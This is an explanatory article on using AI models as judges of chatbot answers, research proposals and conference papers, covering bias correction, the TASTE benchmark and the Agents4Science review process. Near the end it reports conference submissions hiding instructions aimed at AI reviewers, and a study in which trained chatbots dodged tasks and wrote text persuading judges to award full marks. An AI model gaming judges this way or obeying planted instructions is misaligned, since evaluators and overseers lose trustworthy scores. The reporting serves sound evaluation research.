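On material with graded scores, every model agreed better with non-experts than with experts, which is the most relevant result for organisations that use AI to screen expert work. Bavaresco and colleagues speculate that non-experts rely on surface features that AI models pick up easily, while experts apply stricter criteria from their field. The expert and non-expert ratings also come from different data sets, so some of the difference could be due to the tasks. Whether AI models can match expert ratings is a harder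 question for research proposals, which only specialists can rate sensibly.

SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, avoids that confusion because both groups rated the same texts. Three experts and five crowd workers scored every summary for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The experts distinguished between the four criteria, but the crowd workers gave much the same score on all of them. Haldar and colleagues had two open models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, score the summaries and compared the results with the median expert rating. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 on three of the criteria but negative on fluency, at −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. The crowd workers' alpha on fluency was also negative, at −0.39.

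When both untrained people and AI models fail on the same criterion, the problem may be the criterion or the scale. Haldar and colleagues note that their instructions to the models called for text without formatting problems, and that every SummEval summary is in lower case. A judge that marked all of them down for missing capitals would use a lower part of the scale than the experts did, which would lower alpha.

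Their main experiment fits this reading. They recorded the models' internal activity just before each score and trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict the expert rating from it. The probes agreed with the experts better than the models' own scores did in seven of the eight combinations of model and criterion. On fluency, they reached an alpha of about 0.56 for Gemma and 0.60 for Qwen. Haldar and colleagues conclude that the models' internal activity contains more information about quality than their scores do. That is probably right, but the probes were trained on 1,280 expert ratings and the models were given none, so part of the improvement must come from learning how these experts use a five-point scale. This is encouraging for anyone using an AI judge, because a mismatch of scale is much easier to correct than an inability to tell good writing from bad.

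### Correcting biased labels with a small human sample

Some of that repair needs no access to the model's internals. A small set of human labels can remove the AI judge's bias from an estimated average, such as the share of prompts on which people prefer one chatbot to another, even when the source of the bias is unknown.

Suppose a developer has answers from chatbots A and B to 10,000 prompts. An AI judge prefers A on 60% of them. The developer then picks 400 prompts at random and asks people, who don't see the AI's verdicts. On those 400 the AI prefers A 242 times and people prefer A 216 times, so the AI overstates A's share by 26 in 400, or 6.5 points. The corrected estimate for all 10,000 prompts is 60 − 6.5 = 53.5%. As a formula:

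corrected share = AI's share on all items + average of (human label − AI label) on the sample

If the sample is random, the AI's bias toward A appears in it at about the same rate as everywhere else, and the second term removes it. This holds whether the AI favours A because A writes longer answers or because the same company made both. The general method is called prediction-powered inference, a name from a 2023 paper by Angelopoulos and colleagues.

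Using only the 400 human labels, the developer would get an estimate of 54%, with a margin of error of nearly five points. If the AI and the raters agree on 320 of the 400 prompts, the corrected estimate has a margin of a little over four points, which is a modest improvement for 10,000 extra AI labels.

How much the AI's labels add depends on its chance-corrected agreement with people (kappa). A refined version of the method gives the AI's labels less weight when they are less reliable. When both options are about equally popular and the AI has labelled far more items than people have, combining n human labels with the AI's labels is about as informative as having n / (1 − kappa²) human labels alone. At 75% agreement, kappa is 0.5, and 400 human labels become as informative as about 530. At 80% agreement they become as informative as 625, and at 90% as about 1,100. Most of the judges in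 this section agree with people enough to add the equivalent of a third or a half more human labels, but far from enough to replace human labels.

The correction is only as good as the human labels. If raters have seen the AI's verdicts and moved towards them, the measured difference shrinks and some of the bias remains. A sample drawn from one kind of prompt corrects the bias only for that kind. Comparing several systems needs particular care because a judge can be biased by a different amount for each one. For example, *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) uses a human-validated AI judge to compare the business advice of four models. In a study like that, the judge can agree well with humans on average and still overrate one model, so each model's answers need their own human sample.

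The method also corrects only averages, not individual labels. The developer in the example learns that A's true share is nearer 54% than 60%, but not which of the AI's 6,000 votes for A were mistakes. That is enough for ranking chatbots, but it doesn't help a reviewer who needs to know whether the AI was wrong about a particular application.

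## AI judges against researchers on research proposals

Anyone choosing which research to fund has to judge proposals one at a time. Proposals are harder to judge than chatbot answers because even specialists may not know whether an idea was good until someone has spent months working on it.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto ran an early large comparison in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024). They had a language model generate thousands of ideas for natural language processing research. An AI ranker, which compared ideas two at a time, picked the best 49, and Si picked 49 from the same pool by hand. Only 17 ideas were on both lists. Expert reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from gave the hand-picked set an average of 5.34 out of 10, the AI ranker's set 4.85, and ideas written by people 4.68. The gap between the two AI-generated sets was larger than the gap between the AI ranker's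 set and the human-written ideas, though with 49 ideas in each set none of these gaps is very certain.

The reviewers also barely agreed with each other, which left little consistent judgment for an AI judge to match. Si and colleagues split them into halves and compared the two halves' verdicts on the best and worst ideas. Agreement was 56%, where guessing would give 50%. The best AI evaluator they tried reached 53%.

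### Building TASTE

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) aimed to get more consistent labels before testing AI judges on them. Their benchmark consists of pairs of AI safety research proposals, and the task is to identify which proposal in each pair an experienced researcher preferred.

Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote all the proposals. Baig and colleagues started with 93 human-written proposals from Anthropic's Fellows Program, in which fellows spend four months on a safety project. From each one, the model inferred a question that might have prompted it, such as why defences against hidden malicious instructions score well on benchmarks and then fail in use. It then wrote 80 new proposals per question. An AI grader kept the best of every four, leaving 20, and an AI agent, with some human feedback, chose three of these, favouring those that resembled the human-written originals.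 After polishing, the final set had 135 proposals of roughly a page each, three for each of 45 questions.

The researchers therefore saw only the proposals an AI had shortlisted, three out of every 80. An AI judge may be good at telling a hopeless proposal from a decent one, but TASTE can't measure that skill if the shortlisting removed all the hopeless ones.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals, and each question went to four of them. Working alone, they scored each proposal from 1 (a typical language model idea) to 5 (something a full-time safety researcher might propose) and rated their own confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs to discuss their disagreements, and each researcher revised their own scores.

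Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had taken no part in the conversation. Two people who have just argued about a proposal often agree afterwards, sometimes because one has given way, so their agreement is poor evidence that the label is good.

### From 53% to 83% agreement among the same people

Before any discussion, researchers agreed with the other pair on 53% of comparisons, about what coin flips would produce. The figures by confidence and stage are surprising:

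| Researcher's stated confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not improve agreement overall. Agreement reached 68% only in the 65 of 353 comparisons where researchers were strongly confident after talking. Baig and colleagues attribute this higher figure to the combination of discussion and confidence filtering. When they averaged a confident researcher's pre-discussion scores with the partner's, agreement was 57%, which suggests that talking adds something that pooling two opinions does not.

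The evidence for this is thin, however. The rise from 59% to 68% is based on about 70 comparisons at each stage, so its margin of error is around 16 points. More than half of the confident comparisons within questions came from a single researcher, whose agreement with others rose only from 59% across all solo judgments to 62%. Confidence filtering and discussion take so little effort that they are worth using anyway, but it would be premature to treat them as proven.

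The recorded conversations give a better idea of which disagreements discussion can resolve. Baig and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model, sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 17% of them one researcher had misread the proposal, in 9% one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and in 6% both found the text confusing, all of which a conversation can clear up. But 23% came from different expectations about the science, such as whether a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty. In one case, a researcher valued a proposal as a simple first step while the partner thought it lacked novelty, and both kept their rankings after hearing each other out.

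To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. All the scores were on one scale, so they could also pair proposals written for different questions, which gave many more comparisons. For those pairs, requiring a two-point gap raised agreement from 64% to 79%. One proposal appeared in 40 of the resulting 166 pairs, so they limited each proposal to ten pairs, leaving 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals.

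The human figure for these 92 pairs is 77%. To calculate it, Baig and colleagues draw one score for each proposal from the researchers who hadn't discussed it with the labeller, and check which proposal scored higher. The two scores can come from different people, because often nobody in the other discussion pairs had scored both proposals. This can compare a harsh marker's score with a generous one's, so they think 77% is slightly too low. They also report the more usual measure, which uses only pairs where another researcher scored both proposals. It gives 83%, but covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

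Two researchers would independently agree about a pair of these proposals 53% of the time. The 83% agreement rate applies only when the first researcher is sure of a large difference between the proposals.

Unfiltered labels can make a study uninformative without anyone noticing. In a separate exercise with no discussion or confidence ratings, Baig and colleagues had researchers compare paraphrased human proposals with model-written ones. Each side won about half the time, but the raters also agreed with each other only about half the time. Raters choosing at random would have produced the same split whatever the proposals were like, so the split isn't evidence that the human and model proposals were equally good.

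### How the models scored

Baig and colleagues tested 19 models. Each model received two proposals and the instructions given to the researchers, and returned a probability that the labelling researcher had preferred the first. The team ran every pair in both orders, with and without the original question, and averaged the results into one verdict per pair. Claude Fable 5 had the highest agreement with the researchers at 60%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 59% and xAI's Grok 4.5 at 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest at 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then among the strongest models on general tasks, scored 51% and 48%.

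Each label comes from one researcher, so the models don't get the advantage of matching a majority vote. Their scores are uncertain by about ten points either way. If 19 judges flipped coins on 92 pairs, the best would reach 60% about half the time, so Fable 5's score alone is weak evidence of any skill.

Other results make luck a less likely explanation for Fable 5's result. Its score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning effort to 60% at its highest, and from 46% to 58% when it scored proposals one at a time. It was the only model that improved with effort in both formats. It also relied heavily on the researchers' instructions, scoring 46% without them. Adding examples of past ratings to the instructions raised Kimi K3's score to 66% but lowered Opus 5's to 41%. The models' written explanations suggest that many were picking up crude rules from the examples, such as which techniques a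 particular researcher liked.

When Fable 5 saw the questions, it scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, against 76% for people, but only 31% on the 18 pairs that shared a question. With the questions hidden, it scored 61% on the different-question pairs and 47% on the shared-question pairs.

The likely reason is that models reward a proposal for answering the question. Researchers and models had the same instructions to set this aside, since every proposal answered well enough, but 42% of the models' explanations on same-question pairs relied mainly on fit with the question, compared with 5% on the other pairs. Hiding the question improved five leading models by an average of 17 points on the same-question pairs. The size of that effect is uncertain with only 18 pairs, but rewarding fit with the question is a plausible fault in systems trained to follow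 instructions, and it is easy to work around.

Models may also have useful information that their verdicts don't reflect. Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel. The answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51, but hardly at all with the models' own preferences. The models' preferences followed their judgments of which project was more important, and those judgments predicted the researchers' preferences poorly. Similarly, for the news summaries, a probe of a model's internal activity matched experts better than the model's scores did.

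Newer models did not reliably score higher. Claude Haiku 4.5, the oldest model in the test (October 2025), scored 56%, five points more than Claude Opus 5, the newest (July 2026). A judge guessing at random on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, so only a score below about 40% would suggest that a model's preferences were opposed to the researchers' rather than unrelated to them.

### What 92 pairs can establish

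The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and people would have a margin of error of about 13 points if the pairs were independent, but four proposals appear ten times each, so a judge that misreads one of them can get several pairs wrong. On the 52 pairs without those four proposals, people score about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few pairs.

The human figure also depends on which pairs the cap removed. When Baig and colleagues removed pairs at random, the figure ranged from 70% to 82%. And the labels reflect a narrow range of taste, since one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 and another supplied 27. A model could disagree with those two people and still agree with much of the field.

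TASTE therefore shows that none of the tested models predicted these researchers' confident preferences with an accuracy as high as, say, 80%. It doesn't show how the models rank, or whether the best of them is far behind an individual researcher or fairly close.

Some of the labels are probably wrong, so even a perfect judge would score below 100%. If researchers make independent mistakes at the same rate, their 77% agreement with each other means that each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 87%, and Fable 5's score of 60% would mean it is right about 64% of the time.

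### Easy pairs and ten-minute judgments

By design, the filtering leaves mostly easier comparisons. Nearly three-quarters of the researchers' scores were 2s or 3s, so most proposals were close together. The two-point rule removes these close calls, which take up much of a selection committee's time.

Baig and colleagues selected pairs using only the labelling researcher's scores and confidence, and then looked at what the other researchers thought, so the selection need not make the comparison between people and models unfair. Selecting pairs because two researchers agreed on them would have guaranteed high human agreement. However, they chose their rules after seeing that the rules raised agreement in the same data, which probably inflates the human figure somewhat. There is little sign that models do well even on well-supported labels. Fable 5 matched 64% of the 63 labels that the other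 researchers mostly supported and 56% of the 16 that they mostly opposed.

A more serious objection is that neither side had enough time or information to form a considered view. Researchers had 90 minutes alone with 15 proposals and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or about ten minutes per proposal. That is little time to judge whether an experiment would be informative, let alone whether somebody has already done it. The models had no web search and typically produced between a few hundred and a few thousand tokens (word fragments) before answering. On this view, TASTE compares first impressions, and its results provide little evidence of how well either side could judge proposals with more time and access to the literature.

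The objection seems right about the labels. It is less clear that the models needed more time, because extra reasoning helped Fable 5 but not most of the others. Nobody has tested whether access to the literature would help.

Critics also pointed out that the researchers could talk and revise their scores while the models could not. The benchmark's creators replied that a capable reasoning model should gain more from a larger thinking budget than from a prompt to imitate a conversation, but they accepted that it would be more precise to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. That qualification matters because researchers working alone also agreed with each other at roughly chance level.

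In an informal trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues generated 40 proposals with an AI system, picked the two they liked best and entered them in the real selection round for the Fellows Program. The selectors, who didn't know that a model had written them, ranked one 37th of 74 and the other last. This suggests that judgments of proposals can differ widely even when people do all the selecting, though two proposals are very little evidence.

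### Giving the judge a marking scheme

An AI judge might do better if given a list of what a good proposal must contain. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) used such a judge to train an "AI co-scientist", a model that drafts a research plan for a goal set by a person.

Goel and colleagues took goals from published papers and had a language model read each paper to extract the requirements that a sound plan would have to meet. A second model cut these to ten per goal. For example, one goal was to improve the documentation that AI systems use when operating software tools, and its requirements included a rule for when to stop revising. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B wrote the plans without access to the requirements, and a frozen copy of the same model used them to grade the plans. For each requirement, the grader looked for faults in the relevant part of the plan,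 such as vagueness, excessive cost or an overlooked flaw. A requirement counted as met only if the grader found no faults, and the share of requirements met became the reward in training. The researchers also limited the length of the plans, because longer ones tended to score higher.

Machine learning experts then spent 225 hours comparing plans the model wrote before and after training. They preferred the trained model's plans for 70% of goals and approved 84% of the extracted requirements. This result supports Goel and colleagues' argument that the grader's scores could be imperfect as long as they tended to favor better plans. But as with the chatbots trained on AI labels, success in training doesn't show that the grader can judge a single plan reliably.

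The task was also narrower than the one in TASTE. A person had already decided that the goal was worth pursuing, and Goel and colleagues explicitly leave judgments of novelty and scientific value to human researchers. A judge can use a checklist drawn from a finished paper to assess whether a plan handles the known difficulties, but no such paper exists yet for a new proposal.

Goel and colleagues scored the plans in medicine and other fields with a jury of several leading models. As with human raters, voting helps when the judges are better than chance and make different mistakes. On TASTE's same-question pairs, 16 of the 19 models scored below 50% when they could see the question, so a vote among them would probably have made the verdicts worse.

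### Checking proposals against what happened next

All of these comparisons use experts' opinions of proposals as the standard, and there is good reason to doubt those opinions. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang followed up the earlier study by having 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas, some written by people and some by AI. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing the idea's origin. Scores for the AI ideas fell much further than scores for the human ones, erasing the lead the AI ideas had held as proposals. An AI judge that perfectly matched the original reviewers would therefore have overrated the AI ideas too.

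Some researchers have therefore compared models with later outcomes instead of reviewers' judgments. *TastyBench* (Mahajan, Yilin and yix, 2025) asked models which of two projects had gathered citations faster after publication. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly. Citations are a doubtful measure of quality, but they don't depend on a reviewer's ten-minute reading. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models write proposals instead of how well they judge them. It compared proposals that models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with papers researchers published in 2026. The models matched the field's broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches.

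Models do much better when they can see the results of their choices. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to decide what to try next. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the best expert attempts in less than half the computing time (a factor of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) and at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run. But *TasteVal* fixed the research problems in advance, whereas someone reviewing proposals has to decide which problem deserves the work before there are any results.

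## A conference where AI reviewers chose which papers people would read

Reviewers have more evidence for judging a finished paper than a proposal, because the paper includes results. In October 2025, researchers from Stanford University and the company Together AI used AI systems to screen all the papers submitted to a conference, Agents4Science, in the first round of review. AI systems also had to be the main authors of every submission, with people as co-authors.

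Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, describe how the organisers got from 315 submissions to 48 accepted papers:

| Stage | Papers left | What decided it |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 315 | |
| Complete | 253 | Organisers rejected 62 incomplete papers |
| Shortlisted | 79 | An average AI score of at least 4.0 |
| Accepted | 48 | Organisers weighed the AI and expert reviews together |

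GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each scored every complete paper from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), using the reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Each of the 79 shortlisted papers was then read by one human expert. Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) gives 15 September as the submission deadline and 5 October as the decision date, 20 days later. Finding experts to read all 253 papers in that time would have been hard.

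The experts did not see the AI reviews, so their scores are independent evidence about the papers they read, with one exception. Agents4Science had announced that only top-rated papers would reach the experts, so they could infer that the AI reviewers had liked each one. The organisers used both sets of reviews to make the final decisions, so the acceptance of 48 of the 79 papers does not measure how often experts and AI agree.

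### Calibrated for order, not for level

The organisers calibrated the AI reviewers using anonymised papers from the 2022 and 2025 editions of ICLR, another machine learning conference, along with the papers' human scores and acceptance decisions. They gave all three AI reviewers the same instructions, which they repeatedly revised to raise the correlation between each AI reviewer's scores and the average human score.

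Correlation ignores the level of the scores, so a reviewer who marks every paper two points below a colleague still correlates perfectly with that colleague. Tuning for correlation gave the AI reviewers no reason to settle on a common standard, and they didn't:

| AI reviewer | Mean score | Average distance from the expert's score (79 shortlisted papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
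| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The AI reviewers ranked the papers in a moderately similar order, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of reviewers. It is unclear how well their calibration on ICLR papers carried over to Agents4Science, because people wrote most of the ICLR papers and over a third of the Agents4Science submissions were in fields outside AI and machine learning.

A paper that got each reviewer's mean score would average about 3.2, but the shortlist required an average of 4.0, or 12 points in total from the three reviewers. *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?* (2026), one analyst's look at the public scores, reports that GPT-5 never gave more than 4 and Claude never more than 5, while Gemini used the whole scale. A paper with 4 from GPT-5, 4 from Claude and 3 from Gemini would average 3.67 and miss the shortlist, even though GPT-5 never gave a higher score.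 A paper with 2, 4 and 6 from the same reviewers would average exactly 4.0 and make the shortlist.

The analyst attributes Gemini's outsized influence to its high scores, which is only partly right. If Gemini had added a point to every score, more papers would have cleared a fixed bar of 4.0, but their order would not have changed. A reviewer's influence on the order depends on how widely its scores vary. A reviewer whose scores range from 1 to 6 can move a paper's average by up to 1.67 points, while one whose scores range from 1 to 4 can move it by only 1.

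Gemini's scores influenced the three-way average most, but GPT-5's and Claude's also mattered. The same analysis concluded that those two barely mattered, because ranking papers by the average gave a result about 90% correlated with ranking them by Gemini's score alone. But three reviewers with equal spreads and pairwise correlations of 0.48 would each correlate at 0.81 with their average, because each makes up a third of it. If Gemini's scores were spread twice as widely as the others', its correlation with the average would be about 0.90, and GPT-5 and Claude would still each correlate with it at 0.74.

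The organisers could easily have fixed this by subtracting each reviewer's mean from its scores, dividing by the standard deviation, averaging the results for each paper and taking the top 79. Each reviewer would then have had about the same influence on the order, and the number of papers sent to experts would have depended on how many they could read rather than on how leniently the models scored.

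All 751 AI reviews in the analyst's data gave the maximum confidence, 5 out of 5, so confidence couldn't be used to choose which papers to send to people. The human reviewers' confidence averaged 3.5. The analyst suggests using disagreement instead, and sending people the 62 papers that Gemini scored at least 5 and GPT-5 scored at most 2. This is a reasonable idea, but much of the disagreement comes from the models using the scoring scale differently. The gap between a paper's highest and lowest AI scores averaged 2.4 points, and the difference between Gemini's mean score and GPT-5's accounts for 1.9 of those points.

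### What expert scores on 79 papers can tell us

Bianchi and colleagues call GPT-5 and Claude the AI reviewers "most aligned" with the experts, based on the distances in the table. But those distances mostly reflect how high or low each reviewer scored overall. Gemini could not score a paper above 6, so if it outscored the expert on nearly every shortlisted paper, its distance of 2.73 means that the experts averaged no more than about 3.3. A reviewer who gave every paper a 3 without reading it might have come about as close to the experts as GPT-5 did. The distances therefore don't show whether GPT-5 could tell the better shortlisted papers from the worse ones.

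The analyst also found that the AI reviewers' average score was about a point higher than the experts' on papers that both had read. Some of that gap comes from the selection, because papers were shortlisted for their high AI scores, and some of those scores were high by luck. New reviewers would tend to score the same papers lower, just as pupils picked for their top marks in one exam usually do a little worse in the next. The AI reviewers may also have been too generous, but comparing scores only on shortlisted papers exaggerates their generosity.

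Selection also distorts correlations. When all the papers in a sample have similar AI scores, those scores vary too little to predict much, a problem statisticians call restricted range. Suppose AI averages and expert scores both follow a bell curve and would correlate at 0.5 over all 253 papers. Among the top 79 by AI score, the correlation would be only about 0.29. Someone who computed the correlation only on the shortlist would conclude that the AI reviewers were much worse than they were.

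A correlation between AI and human scores is hard to interpret without knowing which papers were included, because leaving out those with middling scores raises it. To validate its AI reviewers, *LLM-REVal* (2025) used 50 ICLR papers with human scores of 1 to 4 and 50 with scores of 6 to 9, and found correlations between 0.40 and 0.59. This left out borderline papers, which reviewers find hardest to judge, and including them would probably have lowered the correlations.

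The biggest gap in the evidence is that no expert read 174 of the complete papers, so nobody knows how many of those the experts would have favoured. In the same imaginary case, with a correlation of 0.5 over all the papers, about 29 of the experts' 48 favourites would have made the AI's shortlist and about 19 would have been among the 174. The AI reviewers would therefore have removed about two-fifths of the papers the experts most wanted, even with a correlation that many people would call respectable.

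At least one rejection looks doubtful. According to *Can AI Replace Human Paper Reviewers?*, Gemini gave a paper the lowest score, 1, for citing a version of GPT-5 that supposedly did not exist. The version did exist, but it was newer than Gemini's training data. The analyst mistakenly lists this as a success for AI fact-checking. Even with the highest scores the other two AI reviewers gave any paper, this one could not have averaged more than 3.33. It may have been a bad paper anyway, but no step in the procedure would have let a person notice the mistake.

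A modest audit would have helped. If 19 of the 174 papers deserved a place, a random sample of 30 would contain about three of them, and the chance of its containing none would be under 3%. Mixed in with the shortlist, those 30 would also have kept the experts' review properly blind. (A research funder can go further and have people confirm each removal.)

The experts' comments suggest the kind of error such an audit might look for. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who reviewed some of the shortlisted papers, said in Science News's *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* (2025) that they were technically correct "but they were neither interesting nor important". James Zou, one of the organisers, says in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026) that AI reviewers are good at finding a number in the text that contradicts a table, but weaker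 at judging novelty or significance. The TASTE results on research proposals fit that view. However, Wechsler saw only papers the AI reviewers had selected, so there may have been no interesting papers among the submissions, or the AI reviewers may have preferred tidy ones.

### When a shortlist beats either party alone

*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias, 2023) examines, in a simple case, whether a person choosing from an AI's shortlist does better than the person or the AI alone. An algorithm ranks n items, exactly one of which is the best, and shows its top k to a person, who picks one. The algorithm and the person both rank the items imperfectly, and the person cannot look beyond those k items.

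They describe the errors with the Mallows model, a standard way to generate noisy rankings. It counts inversions, which are pairs of items in the wrong order. If the true order is A, B, C, the ranking B, A, C has one inversion, because B comes before A. The ranking C, B, A has three, because every pair is the wrong way round. Each inversion makes a ranking less likely by the same factor:

probability of a ranking = (weight per inversion)^(number of inversions) / (sum of this quantity over all rankings)

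A lower weight means a more accurate ranker. With three papers and a weight of 0.5, the six possible rankings come out as follows:

| Ranking | Inversions | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 1 | 38.1% |
| A, C, B | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| B, A, C | 1 | 0.5 | 19.0% |
| B, C, A | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| C, A, B | 2 | 0.25 | 9.5% |
| C, B, A | 3 | 0.125 | 4.8% |

The best paper, A, comes first in the top two rows, so either party working alone finds it 57.1% of the time.

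In the next case, the AI passes its top two papers to an equally accurate person, who chooses between them. The shortlist is A and B 57.1% of the time, A and C 28.6%, and B and C 14.3%. Adding up the rows in which A comes before B gives a 66.7% probability that the person prefers A to B. The same sum for A and C gives 76.2%. The AI and the person together therefore pick A, the best paper, with probability 0.571 × 0.667 + 0.286 × 0.762, which is 59.9%.

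The gain is small because the person introduces almost as many errors as they correct. In 20.0% of cases the AI ranked A second and the person chose it, but in 17.2% the AI ranked A first and the person chose the other paper. A person who always took the AI's first choice would choose A 57.1% of the time, the same as the AI alone.

Donahue and colleagues prove that a person and an algorithm together find the best item more often than either would alone if the two are equally accurate, their errors are independent, their rankings follow the Mallows model and the shortlist has exactly two items. This holds for any total number of items greater than two.

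The person's accuracy matters more than the AI's, because the AI only has to get the best paper onto the list, while the person has to pick it. Suppose one party has a weight of 0.4, and so finds the best paper 64.1% of the time alone, while the other stays at 57.1%. If the person is the better judge, the pair succeeds 64.4% of the time, slightly more than the person alone. If the AI is the better judge, the pair succeeds 62.3% of the time, less than the AI alone. In their analysis of three items and a shortlist of two, Donahue and colleagues find that a person can gain from working with a somewhat less accurate algorithm, but an algorithm gains from working with a less accurate person only when the two are almost equally accurate. These results count against the common assumption that a human final decision is always a safeguard.

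The benefit also depends on the person's ranking being independent of the AI's. Donahue and colleagues model anchoring, a pull towards the AI's order, by counting a ranking's inversions against two orders, the true one and the AI's:

distance = (1 − w) × inversions against the true order + w × inversions against the AI's order

At w = 0 the AI has no influence. At w = 1 the person treats the AI's order as the truth, but still makes random mistakes in following it. In the three-paper example, the pair's chance of picking the best paper falls quickly as w rises:

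| Weight on the AI's order (w) | Pair finds the best paper |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59.9% |
| 0.25 | 57.0% |
| 0.5 | 53.8% |
| 1 | 47.6% |

A quarter of the weight is enough to eliminate the advantage. For full anchoring, Donahue and colleagues prove that the pair does worse than the algorithm alone whenever the person chooses among at least two items but not all of them, however accurate either party is. This is because the person adds mistakes without adding information. Copying the AI's first choice would be better, at 57.1%. In simulations with five items, the pair kept some benefit under partial anchoring when the anchoring was weak or the shortlist was short. A second model of noisy rankings gave a similar pattern.

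The organisers of Agents4Science kept this kind of anchoring low by hiding the AI reviews. They could not rule out the other threat to independence, that people and AI make the same mistakes without influencing each other. Tuning the AI reviewers to match human scores may have made this more likely, since an AI that has learned reviewers' blind spots will not make up for them. The model also differs greatly from a real conference, which accepts dozens of papers instead of one and cannot ask its experts to read everything. It is still useful for showing that the person reading a shortlist needs to contribute something the AI lacks.

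### Once a score decides, authors aim at it

Agreement between AI and human scores can also fall after a conference starts to rely on the AI scores. When nothing depends on a score, a paper gets a high one mostly by having the qualities the reviewer looks for. Once the score determines which papers get read, authors benefit from raising it, even in ways that don't improve the paper.

The Agents4Science organisers ran an automated check for hidden instructions aimed at the AI reviewers. They found two submissions that contained them and accepted neither. The check is useful, but it may have missed other attempts.

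Authors can have this effect without cheating. Agents4Science promised to publish its reviewers' prompts, and anyone can pay to use the underlying models, so authors facing a similar panel could score their own drafts before submitting. If an AI panel's average has a random error of half a point, the highest-scoring of ten equally good drafts will score nearly 0.8 points above its true level, which would be enough to put a 3.3 paper on the shortlist. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports a related problem, which is that having an AI rewrite a paper raises the scores it gets from AI reviewers. This is less worrying if human reviewers also prefer the rewritten versions, because some of the improvement may then be real.

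The clearest evidence of what sustained pressure does to an AI judge comes from a training study by Meta and Yale, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained small AI judges to imitate the scores of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained chatbots to earn high scores from the small judges. On ordinary answers, the small judges agreed closely with the larger model. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.88 for a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored without reasoning first, and 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring.

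These figures did not predict how training would turn out. Chatbots trained against judges that did not reason ended up with nearly perfect scores from those judges, while their scores from the larger model fell. Chatbots trained against the reasoning judges scored highly with both. But when the researchers read 100 answers from one of these chatbots, they found that it had consistently avoided the task and written text designed to convince a judge that its answer deserved full marks.

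The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares answers, the small chatbot beat the reference model about 90% of the time and ranked above Gemini 2.5. The trick still worked on gpt-oss-120b when warnings were added to the instructions.

That experiment used an AI rather than a person as the standard, and the chatbots needed hundreds of rounds of training to find the trick. Conference authors don't get that many attempts at a hidden panel. But the trick transferred to GPT-4.1, so an author could practise on one model and submit to another. Organisers who measure agreement on last year's papers should expect lower agreement on papers written with this year's AI reviewers in mind.

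### Rating the criticisms instead of the verdicts

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, argue that matching human verdicts is too narrow a test of an AI reviewer. Human verdicts are inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and each time one committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. The committees reached different decisions on 26% of the papers in 2014 and 23% in 2021, a kappa of only about a third. Verdicts also leave out the reasons behind them, so two reviewers can both recommend rejection, one for a fatal flaw and the other because of a misreading.

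Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists first decided whether each criticism was correct. They then rated the significance of the correct ones and, for those that mattered at least a little, judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The human criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers. The AI reviewers could open each paper's supplementary files and code and search the web.

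| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

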